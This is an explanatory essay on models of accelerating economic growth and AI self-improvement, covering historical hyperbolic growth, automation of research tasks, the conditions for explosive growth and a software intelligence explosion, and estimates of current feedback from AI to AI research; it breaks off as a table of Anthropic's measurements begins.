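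| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.037% |

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, concedes in the discussion of the essay that the estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He thinks this removes only one piece of evidence, because growth was extremely slow before farming and clearly accelerated after 1500, when the records are better. Garfinkel replies that even the later acceleration had unusual causes. For example, potatoes and maize from the Americas fed a population surge in the Old World, which could happen only once.

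He also doubts that innovation drove most growth before the modern era. Farming societies grew largely by clearing land, acquiring draught animals and spreading existing crops to new places. He reports that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. The model predicts such growth only if r exceeds land's share in production, which is uncertain. Kremer estimated a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, so r was 2, but he assumed that modern research effort grows only as fast as the population, at 1 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues instead measured research spending, which grew much faster than the population, and their figures give an r of about 0.3. That is just below the threshold if land's share is one third, a figure Kremer considers generous. It is well above the threshold if the share is one tenth, as Kremer assumes in a version of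 the model that includes capital.

### One curve or a few jumps

In a rival account, growth jumped from one steady rate to another a few times. Hanson (2000) described history as a sequence of exponential periods, roughly those of hunting, farming and industry. This account has some appeal because the three kinds of society seem to grow by different means. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. Garfinkel considers a single transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as consistent with the evidence as a long period of hyperbolic growth, but does not claim that it is much more likely.

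Christiano objects that a model with three growth rates and two dates of change can fit almost anything. He simulated economies that accelerate continuously but with random interruptions, and found that two unrelated exponentials often fit the results well, even though no jump took place. The jumps also lack an agreed cause. Garfinkel lists seven differences between farming and industrial economies, from energy to education, and Christiano answers that seven separate causes would produce a gradual change unless something made them all shift together. Economic historians do propose linked causes. In Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

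Roodman's model gives some support to the idea that growth accelerated in jumps. Fitted to output up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance of an economy as large as that of 1820. In his comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that the episodes may all be over, but he points out that jumps do not rule out a future explosion. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps and expected that another could make the economy double every few weeks or even days. His account has the same data problem, since his series of world output also uses McEvedy and Jones's population figures.

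For most of the past, the evidence is too poor to choose between the two accounts. Even *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends an argument that relies on past acceleration, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)". Dates derived by extending a hyperbola therefore deserve little weight. The evidence for the loop is better than for any particular curve. Every estimate shows far faster growth in the twentieth century than in any ancient period, and population growth fell once higher incomes stopped leading to more children.

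### When a loop is strong enough to accelerate

In the theory behind the loop, growth accelerates when research effort rises fast enough with technology to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If a 1 per cent rise in A eventually raises research effort by m per cent, the condition is that m times r is above 1. For Malthus's farmers, m was about 3. After the demographic transition, better technology no longer brought more people, so it no longer raised research effort in this way.

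Historical data cannot show the value of m for machines. A reader of *1960 the Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* suggests that AI would remove the limit that population sets, because AI systems can copy themselves. But more people meant more research of every kind because people could always do every part of it. More AI systems would have the same effect only if they could also do every part, or if people could keep up with the parts AI couldn't do.

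## When machines do the research

People in rich societies no longer have more children when their incomes rise, but they can spend the extra income on machines. If machines can do research, higher output once again leads to more research. In Davidson's terms, capital and technology have not had increasing returns by themselves, but they would with enough automation.

Machines that do research create two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, better technology speeds up research directly. For example, a more efficient program lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips. This loop requires someone to decide to invest and then build something.

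### Replacing researchers one task at a time

Aghion and colleagues treat research as a list of tasks, each done by people until it is automated. This automation has been going on for a long time. Computers already analyse data and solve equations, and machines sequence genomes.

Let f be the automated share of research tasks, K the number of machines and P the number of people in research. In the simplest case, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, and research effort is

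R = K^f P^(1−f).

If machines do half the tasks, using a hundred times as many machines multiplies research effort by ten. People still do the other half, but in this formula more work on some tasks can always make up for less work on others.

Suppose that output is A times the number of workers, that people invest a constant fraction of it in machines, and that λ is 1. The population and the number of researchers grow at a rate n. If β is greater than f, A eventually grows at a rate of n/(β−f). If β is 3.1, the estimate for the whole economy, and n is 1 per cent a year, that rate is 0.32 per cent a year without automation, 0.38 per cent when machines do half of research and 0.48 per cent when they do all of it, so even complete automation of research speeds up growth by only about half.

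If β is below f, however, growth accelerates until A becomes infinite at a finite date. Under complete automation, where f is 1, this happens whenever β is below 1. Aghion and colleagues doubt that β will be below 1, because ideas may get harder to find for any researcher, human or AI.

The elasticity of substitution matters as much as β does. The table gives their main cases for research, with β above zero.

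| Tasks that machines do | Elasticity of substitution | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | below 1 | the old rate, from a higher level |
| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks is added each year | below 1 | a higher steady rate |
| A fixed share | exactly 1 | a higher steady rate, or a singularity if the loop is strong enough |
| A fixed share | above 1 | a singularity under fairly general conditions |
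| All | any | a singularity if β is below 1 |

In the second row, growth is steady because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines are so plentiful that the automated tasks take almost no time. If machines take over half of the remaining tasks, each task that is left gets twice as many people and only half as many tasks slow research down, so research goes four times as fast. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, research effort grows by about 2 per cent a year with no new researchers. With β at 3.1, A then grows by 0.65 per cent a year.

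Their example of a Type I explosion comes from automating production instead of research.

### When capital and ideas feed each other

Complete automation is not necessary for a singularity if the elasticity is 1. Aghion and colleagues show this with two equations, one for capital and one for ideas. Let machines do a share α of the tasks in production, so that output is

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α).

People invest a fraction s of output, machines never wear out, and the numbers of workers and researchers are constant. The growth rates of capital and ideas are then

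g_K = s L^(1−α) A^σ K^(−(1−α)),

g_A = δ P^(1−f) K^f A^(−β).

Each equation contains one force that raises growth and one that lowers it. Better technology raises output and so speeds up investment, while having more machines already makes the next percentage gain harder to afford. More machines speed up research, while a higher A makes the next idea harder to find. Taking logarithms and asking how each side changes over time gives

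growth rate of g_K = σ g_A − (1−α) g_K,

growth rate of g_A = f g_K − β g_A.

The first line is zero when g_K is σ/(1−α) times g_A. So a technology level that is 1 per cent higher eventually brings σ/(1−α) per cent more capital. By the second line, 1 per cent more capital eventually raises the technology level by f/β per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in technology that goes once around the loop therefore comes back as an improvement of

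σf / ((1−α)β) per cent.

If this number is above 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the one before, and growth explodes. Put another way, the strength of the loop between capital and ideas, σf, has to exceed the product of the two kinds of diminishing returns, (1−α) in production and β in research. (In the terms used for Malthus's farmers, m is now σf/(1−α) and r is 1/β.)

To see that growth becomes infinite and does not merely accelerate, take a weighted geometric average of the two growth rates, z = g_K^p × g_A^(1−p), with p between 0 and 1. The two lines above give

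growth rate of z = [(1−p)f − p(1−α)] g_K + [pσ − (1−p)β] g_A.

Whenever σf is greater than (1−α)β, some value of p makes both brackets positive. Call the smaller bracket c. The growth rate of z is then at least c(g_K + g_A). Because g_K + g_A is always greater than z, their average, dz/dt is greater than cz², and z becomes infinite no later than a hyperbola with ε = 1 would.

Philip Trammell noticed a mistake in the original proof of this result and supplied a correct proof, which left the condition unchanged. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, reports that he had always suspected there was a shorter proof and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him a proof that he calls elegant.

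If machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, and β is 0.5, the loop has a strength of 2σ, so growth explodes if σ is above one half. The explosion can still be far off. If σ is 1, an economy that starts with ideas growing at 2 per cent a year and capital at 3 per cent would take 200 years to reach infinite output. If σ is still 1 but β is 3.1, machines would have to do about 76 per cent of the tasks in both sectors before growth exploded.

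### A network of research sectors

The figure of 76 per cent does not account for improvements in the machines themselves. In the two-equation model, machines stay the same, and better technology only helps people afford more of them. But an AI worker also becomes cheaper when software or chips improve, and both can improve far faster than technology in general. Davidson and colleagues therefore divide research into three sectors, software, chip quality and everything else, and add a fourth that produces goods and services.

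The number of AI workers in their model is the quantity of chips multiplied by the quality of each chip and the efficiency of the software. AI does a share f of the tasks that people used to do in each sector, with a separate f for each. Growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1.

S, H, A and Y stand for software, chip hardware, general technology and output, and 1−α is labour's share of income. Each term measures the eventual percentage increase in the number of AI workers from having 1 per cent more of them now.

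**The software term is f_S/β_S.** When the number of AI workers rises by 1 per cent, research effort in software rises by f_S per cent. This eventually raises software efficiency by f_S/β_S per cent, which increases the number of AI workers the same chips can run by the same percentage.

**Chip quality, f_H/β_H.** The steps are the same, except that each chip does more computing.

**Output, f_Y.** The extra AI workers raise output by (1−α)f_Y per cent, because labour's tasks have a weight of 1−α in production. Some of the extra output pays for more buildings, tools and other ordinary capital, which raises output again. As in Solow's model, this eventually multiplies the gain by 1/(1−α), so output ends up f_Y per cent higher and buys f_Y per cent more chips.

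The term for **general research** is f_A/((1−α)β_A). General technology rises by f_A/β_A per cent. Ordinary capital again multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α), and the additional output buys chips.

The software and chip-quality terms are technological loops because they raise the number of AI workers even if nobody buys another chip. The other two terms work through spending.

Estimates from past research give β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1. With labour's share at 60 per cent, complete automation of all four sectors would make the terms 1 for output, 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.54 for general research. Their sum is 7.54, so automating 1/7.54 of the tasks in every sector is enough, or 13 per cent. (Any labour share between 55 and 70 per cent gives the same rounded answer.)

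| Sectors that AI helps with | Strength of the loop if AI did every task there | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four, equally | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, which just reaches the line |
| Production only | 1 | 100%, which just reaches the line |
| General research only | 0.54 | not even 100% |

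Chips dominate because each doubling of their quality has made the next one only slightly harder. Automating one per cent of chip research does five times as much for the condition as automating one per cent of production, and about nine times as much as automating one per cent of general research. (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a wider audience, say that chips count about ten times as much as final goods, but their condition gives five.)

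The last row is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. Even when AI does all general research, growth doesn't explode, because 3.1 is a steep rise in difficulty and the benefits have to pass through the rest of the economy before they lead to more chips.

Growth rises even before automation reaches the threshold at which growth explodes, because each additional per cent of tasks automated strengthens the feedback from earlier automation. According to the column, automating 8 per cent of tasks everywhere would double the economy's steady growth rate, and the last few points before the 13 per cent threshold would raise it far more.

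### The six-year simulation

The condition shows whether growth explodes but not how soon. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, which are fast by economic standards. With AI doing all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

With the same β values, software contributes 1 to the condition, chips 0.25, output 0.05 and general research 0.03, which add up to 1.33. Software research on its own would only sustain its pace, so the whole margin above 1 comes from AI doing 5 per cent of tasks in the other three sectors, mostly from chips. The next table varies the difficulty of software research and the share of tasks that AI does in the other three sectors, with software research always fully automated. Growth explodes where the sum is above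 1.

| β for software | No automation elsewhere | 5% elsewhere | 10% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.15 |

At a β of 1.5, which means returns to software research of 0.67, the simulated economy no longer explodes. That value is well within the range of estimates for AI software, 0.5 to 3.3. An extra 5 per cent of automation in the other sectors would restore the explosion. The simulation is sensitive to both numbers, so its six-year figure is not a reliable forecast if either is uncertain. The column calls the result illustrative and adds that, near the threshold for an explosion, output might take many decades to become infinite.

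If we ignore population growth and wear on the machines, halving every initial growth rate doubles every waiting time, so six years would become twelve. This is because the change in each growth rate then depends only on products of growth rates, as in the two-equation case.

The simulation also lets improvements take effect without a fixed delay, so Ord's objection about generation time applies to it. The objection is especially strong for chips, since somebody has to build the factory before researchers or AI systems can use chips with a better design.

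### Whether thirteen per cent is believable

Thirteen per cent seems far too low, since people would still be doing 87 per cent of the work. The figure depends mostly on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. In that case, a millionfold increase in AI workers who can do 13 per cent of research tasks multiplies research effort by six, and another millionfold increase does so again. If the elasticity were 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI workers could raise research effort by no more than 32 per cent, because people would still have to do the other tasks.

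The second factor of six is hard to believe, because a biologist who can have any amount of data analysed immediately still has to wait for her cells to grow. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI, and the column states that the 13 per cent figure assumes there are none. They argue that AI will keep taking over new tasks, and that growth can still explode if it does so fast enough.

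That answer also means giving up the premise that the automated shares are fixed. Fixed shares keep the condition simple, but they make the 13 per cent figure hard to compare with real economies. An economy below that threshold today may cross it later if the shares keep rising, while bottlenecks may prevent explosive growth in an economy above it until AI has taken over much more. A task also counts as automated in the model only if adding AI workers gets more of it done. A programmer who has to check every line that an AI writes still limits how much code the team can use.

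The premise about chips looks more fragile at first. The β of 0.2 describes past progress, and Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) cites experts who think current chipmaking methods are approaching fundamental limits. The table shows how the thresholds change if chip research becomes harder and the other values stay the same.

| β for chips | All four sectors equally | Software and chip research | Chip research only |
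|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | not even 100% |

Even if improving chips became as hard as improving technology in general, automating 35 per cent of all tasks would be enough to make growth explode. The claim that chip research alone could cause an explosion depends on Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip density, while the claim about partly automating the whole economy depends much more on the elasticity.

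For decades, engineers have designed chips using computers that themselves run on chips. If automating a fifth of chip research is enough for an explosion, one should have happened long ago. Part of the explanation may be that the estimate of β_H ignores the computers' help and is therefore too low. Suppose that computers did a fifth of the work throughout. Spending on research grew by 7 per cent a year, and the computers bought with some of that money improved by about 35 per cent a year. True research effort would then have grown by 7 per cent plus a fifth of 35 per cent, or 14 per cent a year. Dividing by the 35 per cent growth in density gives a β of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and a loop with a strength of only 0.2/0.4, or one half.

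The same arithmetic works for any other starting share. If computers already did a share f₀ of chip research, β_H is 0.2 + f₀, so the old loop always had a strength below 1, as it must have had for progress to stay steady. The 20 per cent threshold therefore applies only to new automation, meaning AI would need to take over 20 percentage points of chip research beyond the share computers already did.

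Finally, the loops continue only if people or firms want to pay for the next round. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, every innovation has two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. If machines make the first step very fast, each new product soon loses its market to the next one. Firms then have little reason to pay people for the second step, and growth can slow or even stop. This matters less if AI can do both steps, or if a government or a single large company pays for the research and keeps the gains from the whole series of products.

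Better numbers in the condition can't settle any of these doubts, because nobody has yet estimated the economic loops directly. Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated the returns to AI research, leave those direct estimates to future work, along with treating software, hardware and data separately.

### Forethought's odds for each loop

A year before the working paper appeared, Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gave rough probabilities for three loops in a note. The note drew on mathematics that Halperin and Houlden were developing and, like the condition, adds up the returns to research in different loops. In the note, progress accelerates if each advance in AI capability, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. The probabilities assume that AI does all the relevant work and that nobody deliberately slows it down.

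| Loop | Forethought's estimate of r | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | around 1, perhaps slightly higher | 50% | |
| AI improves chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| AI and robots build more chips | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For software, the note cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The later paper's β_S of 1 is near the middle of that range, so a 50 per cent chance is about what one would expect.

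For chip technology, Forethought starts from the r of about 5 that Moore's law gives and reduces it to 3, on the assumption that human thinking makes up only 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research. (The rest would include laboratories and equipment.) It then doubles the 3 to 6, because better chips allow a laboratory to train a more capable model as well as run more copies. It lowers the result to 4 because the easiest improvements are made first, and then somewhat further because some experts expect chip progress to reach limits. The doubling is the least certain adjustment, but an r of 3 without it would still be far above 1. The 35 per cent chance of failure therefore reflects doubt about whether the past is any guide to future chips.

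Chip production is different because it requires physical work. If robots can build the factories and more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the output of both chips and robots, so r is at least 1 before anyone improves the technology. This corresponds to complete automation of production in the network model, where f_Y is 1 and any progress in the other sectors raises the sum above the threshold. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

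If the three loops were independent, there would be an 82.5 per cent chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough alone, and a 96.5 per cent chance that at least one of the three was. The combined odds should be higher still, because loops that are too weak separately can succeed together. Forethought gives lower figures, 75 and 90 per cent, because it expects that if one loop fails, the others are more likely to fail too. For example, if more computing power does not make AI much more intelligent, both chip loops are weak, and if more intelligence does not help much with research, all three are.

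Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods. The probabilities cover only whether there is acceleration, so even a 90 per cent chance is compatible with growth that takes decades to become dramatic. The software loop has the lowest probability of the three, but it is the only one that can run without new chips or factories.

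## AI software that improves itself on fixed computing power

If a laboratory stops buying chips once its AI systems can do every part of AI research, it can get more research done only by improving the software, so that the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or dies away depends on how hard the improvements are to find. The best-known argument for an explosion leaves out this difficulty.

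### Good's argument and its missing premise

That argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
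4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, provided the best machine people can build isn't already the best possible. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work. But step 4 needs a further premise about how large each improvement is and how long it takes.

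Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 150, and each later machine gains half as much as the one before. The scores run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 200. Or suppose each machine scores twice as high as the last but takes three times as long to design. Ability then rises without limit, but at an ever slower pace.

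Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something outside the loop holds the loop back. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, describes the missing quantity as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence comes from using intelligence to improve itself. He treats it as an open problem.

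### From better software to more researchers

The idea production function can supply the premise. Let C be the laboratory's computing power, which stays fixed, and let A be algorithmic efficiency, here the number of AI researchers that one unit of computing power can run. The laboratory then has CA researchers. If they do all the research, R = CA, and

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

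Efficiency appears twice in the middle expression. More efficient software means more researchers, which contributes A^λ, and the effect of old ideas on the search for new ones contributes A^(1−β). As before, the percentage growth rate rises with A if r is above 1.

Computing power does not appear in that condition, so adding chips speeds up progress without changing whether the condition holds. With λ at 0.6, doubling a laboratory's chips makes its progress about 1.5 times as fast.

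With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the exponent on A exceeds 1 by 0.1. If efficiency initially grows fast enough to triple in a year, its continuous growth rate is 1.10 per year, and A reaches infinity after 1/(0.1 × 1.10) years, or about nine years. If automating the research first multiplies that rate by ten, the time falls to about eleven months. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls from the start.

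The next table shows each of these cases from the day of automation, with a tenfold jump in pace. The middle column shows the borderline case, in which λ and β are both 0.5.

| Months since automation | Gain in efficiency, r = 0.8 | Gain in efficiency, r = 1 | Gain in efficiency, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 times | 16 times | 25 times |
| 6 | 80 times | 240 times | 2,900 times |
| 9 | 410 times | 3,800 times | 35 million times |
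| 12 | 1,700 times | 59,000 times | infinite since month 11 |

An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart in the first three months. Even in the left-hand column, where progress is slowing, efficiency rises 1,700-fold in the first year. That is almost seven years of progress at the old pace, and the pace doesn't fall back to its pre-automation level for another seven years. The equation would probably have failed by then, since efficiency would have risen ten-billion-fold. So if the initial jump is large, progress in the first year is very fast whether r is above or below 1.

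With λ = 0.6, a tenfold jump in pace takes 46 times as much research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy. A laboratory that could train a leading model in early 2025 could then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

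But the first AI systems able to do the whole job might do it very inefficiently. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that efficiency, which they think was doubling every six months, would start doubling every month or two, three to six times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the model would then reach infinity in one and a half to three years instead of eleven months.

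The value of r does not determine the date either. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the exponent exceeds 1 by 0.17 instead of 0.1, and the eleven months fall to six and a half. Studies that report only r can therefore show whether the model accelerates, but calculating the date also requires assuming a value for λ.

### Whether r is above 1 when the chips stay fixed

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The model starts with one researcher, who takes two months to write the two papers needed to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, they take three months. If the one after that needs eighteen, the four researchers then running take four and a half months, so progress is slowing toward a halt.

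If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first takes two months, the second a month and a half, and the third just over a month. Infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Each doubling is faster than the last only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

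They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. This equals λ/β when λ is 1, so their model ignores duplication. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. If the first takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year, and progress then slows markedly. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last. Starting again from a month, the first five doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit within 81 days.

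To estimate r, they start with Erdil and colleagues' estimates for chess, computer vision and other software, giving most weight to the 1.4 for computer vision. They add a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution.

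They then adjust for what these figures leave out.

| Reason for the adjustment | Effect on r |
|---|---|
| Better prompting, fine-tuning and faster running of models multiply the gains from better training | up to 2 times higher |
| New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss | perhaps 2 times higher |
| Past researchers had more computing power every year, and these researchers would not | about 2 times lower |

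The two upward adjustments lead them to a range of about 1 to 4. The downward one brings it to about 0.5 to 2.

The answer depends on the three factors, and nobody has measured any of them. The downward adjustment alone lowers the estimate from 1.4 to 0.7. Adding one of the two upward adjustments brings it back to 1.4, and adding both raises it to 2.8. The geometric midpoint of Eth and Davidson's final range is exactly 1, which fits the 50 per cent chance that Forethought later gave the software loop. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way.

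The r of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues found already counts growth in computing power as research effort, so halving it for the same reason would correct for new chips twice. (Frozen chips would also limit the number of experiments, whichever estimate one starts from.)

If technology alone determined the outcome, an r of exactly 1 would be an odd coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to steady anyway. Governments tightened restrictions when Covid cases rose and dropped them when cases fell, and they might similarly restrict AI research when it seemed too fast and ease the restrictions when it seemed too slow.

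### How far software could improve

Past estimates of r cannot hold forever, because any given set of chips has some best possible software, and r falls towards zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability, since humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Eth and Davidson also expect that training the first fully automated researchers will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for more efficient training.

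The limit on efficiency has little effect on whether an explosion starts, but it greatly affects how big the explosion gets. In the case with an r of 1.2 and a tenfold jump in pace, efficiency has risen a thousandfold after 5.4 months, a millionfold after 8.2 months and a trillionfold after 10.2 months. If one forecaster put the limit at a millionfold improvement and another at a trillionfold, they would differ by two months about when the explosion ends. The first would expect it to deliver thirteen years of progress at the old pace, and the second twenty-five.

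Davidson and Houlden simulate many explosions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), with r between 0.4 and 3.6 and an assumed range for the ceiling on software improvement. They got that range by asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the results. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two called these limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should have been much wider, with more probability on really dramatic explosions.

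Widening the range in both directions would add small explosions as well as large ones, but it would extend the upper end much further, because the total improvement cannot fall below zero, whereas a higher ceiling can raise it by many powers of ten.

### The threshold of 15 per cent

AI systems do not yet do all AI research, so a 1 per cent improvement in software does not yet bring 1 per cent more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have a version of the condition that works at any stage. Acceleration sustains itself, with the supply of people and chips held fixed, if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

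r × (rise in research effort from 1 per cent more AI capability) × (rise in capability from 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

A 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly changes the flow of new ideas by 1−β per cent. It also raises capability, which raises research effort by m per cent and so changes the flow by a further λm per cent. The percentage growth rate rises if 1−β+λm > 1. Since r = λ/β, this is equivalent to rm > 1, the same condition that applied to Malthus's farmers. In the fully automated laboratory above, m was 1. When people and AI work together in a laboratory, m is the product of the second and third elasticities.

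Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Each extra point on the index counts as an equal proportional rise in capability. In past data, doubling the computing power used to train a model goes with about 4.5 more points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In logarithms the figure is 6.5 points, and with r at 1 the condition becomes

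rise in research effort per point > 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

If algorithmic efficiency triples, models gain about 7.1 points. At the threshold of 15 per cent a point, compounded continuously, that gain also triples research effort. Because r is 1, this is just enough for efficiency to triple again in the same time.

The paper gives the example of two models made by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if adopting the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

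To see how much a point is actually worth, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. There was no conclusive evidence at the time that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known study found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In the meantime, staff at Anthropic had reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. So the estimate is

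ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point.

The strength of the loop is therefore 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. At 15 per cent a point, the same 16 points would have raised research effort about twelvefold. If the calculation is right, AI speeds up its own development, but progress would still slow if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing.

### What is weakest in the calculation

The most doubtful step treats fourfold output per person as fourfold research effort. Research also uses computers for experiments, and making engineers more productive doesn't add computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has a weight of one third, quadrupling its output multiplies research effort by only 1.6, which lowers the estimate from 9 to 3 per cent a point. They acknowledge this problem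 and think the fourfold claim itself is very likely too high, so they regard 9 per cent as an upper estimate.

The value of r could push the verdict in the other direction, because the threshold is 15 per cent divided by r.

| r | Rise in research effort needed per point | Rise needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 137 times |
| 1 | 15% | 12 times |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5.2 times |
| 2.1 | 7% | 3.2 times |
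| 3.3 | 5% | 2.1 times |

Ho's best guess that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year gives an r of 2.1 if research effort triples. At that value, a genuine fourfold rise in research effort would be more than enough to sustain the loop. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on the older, lower estimate of algorithmic progress. But if labour's weight is one third, r must exceed 5 for the loop to sustain itself, and hardly any estimate for AI software is that high.

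A smaller problem is that the fourfold claim concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model that scores 16 points more. Another is that an average over 16 points hides any change in what each point is worth. If the whole gain came with the last eight points, each of those was worth 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point probably is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

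Their paper also describes a method that doesn't rely on surveys, but they lack the data to complete it. The method treats each extra point of capability as equivalent to running a certain percentage more copies of the AI. Older estimates of that percentage range from 15 to 30. Multiplying it by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the rise in research effort per point. If r is 1, the laboratory would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold at 30%, and even the whole budget would not be enough at 15%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this share is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

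Both routes therefore put today's loop below the threshold when r is 1. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a METR note, they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but find none of them overwhelming, so they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The same condition as a reproduction number

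Epidemiologists call the number of people whom each patient infects the reproduction number, and an epidemic grows if it is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and the building of the next model, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. When AI does all the research and none of the benefit is lost, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so the reproduction number equals r.

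A bigger research budget does not change the reproduction number, just as extra chips did not change r. A company can therefore advance very quickly while its reproduction number is below 1, and its progress may look no different just after the number passes 1.

Burtsev shows that if a gain takes time τ to improve further research, the pace of progress can grow no faster than ln(reproduction number)/τ, however much research effort a laboratory has. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the pace takes at least 1.9 years to double. The smooth equation with the same r reached infinity in eleven months, so when r is close to 1, the delay affects the forecast more than anything else.

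He then lets laboratories learn from one another. If each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gain in one also produces 0.4 of a gain in the other, the pair has a combined number of 1.1, enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. An estimate based on one company's staff and models, like the 9 per cent, could miss this feedback.

### What the laboratories have measured

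Most of the detailed evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic collected all the figures in the table and used its own model as the judge for two of the rows.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
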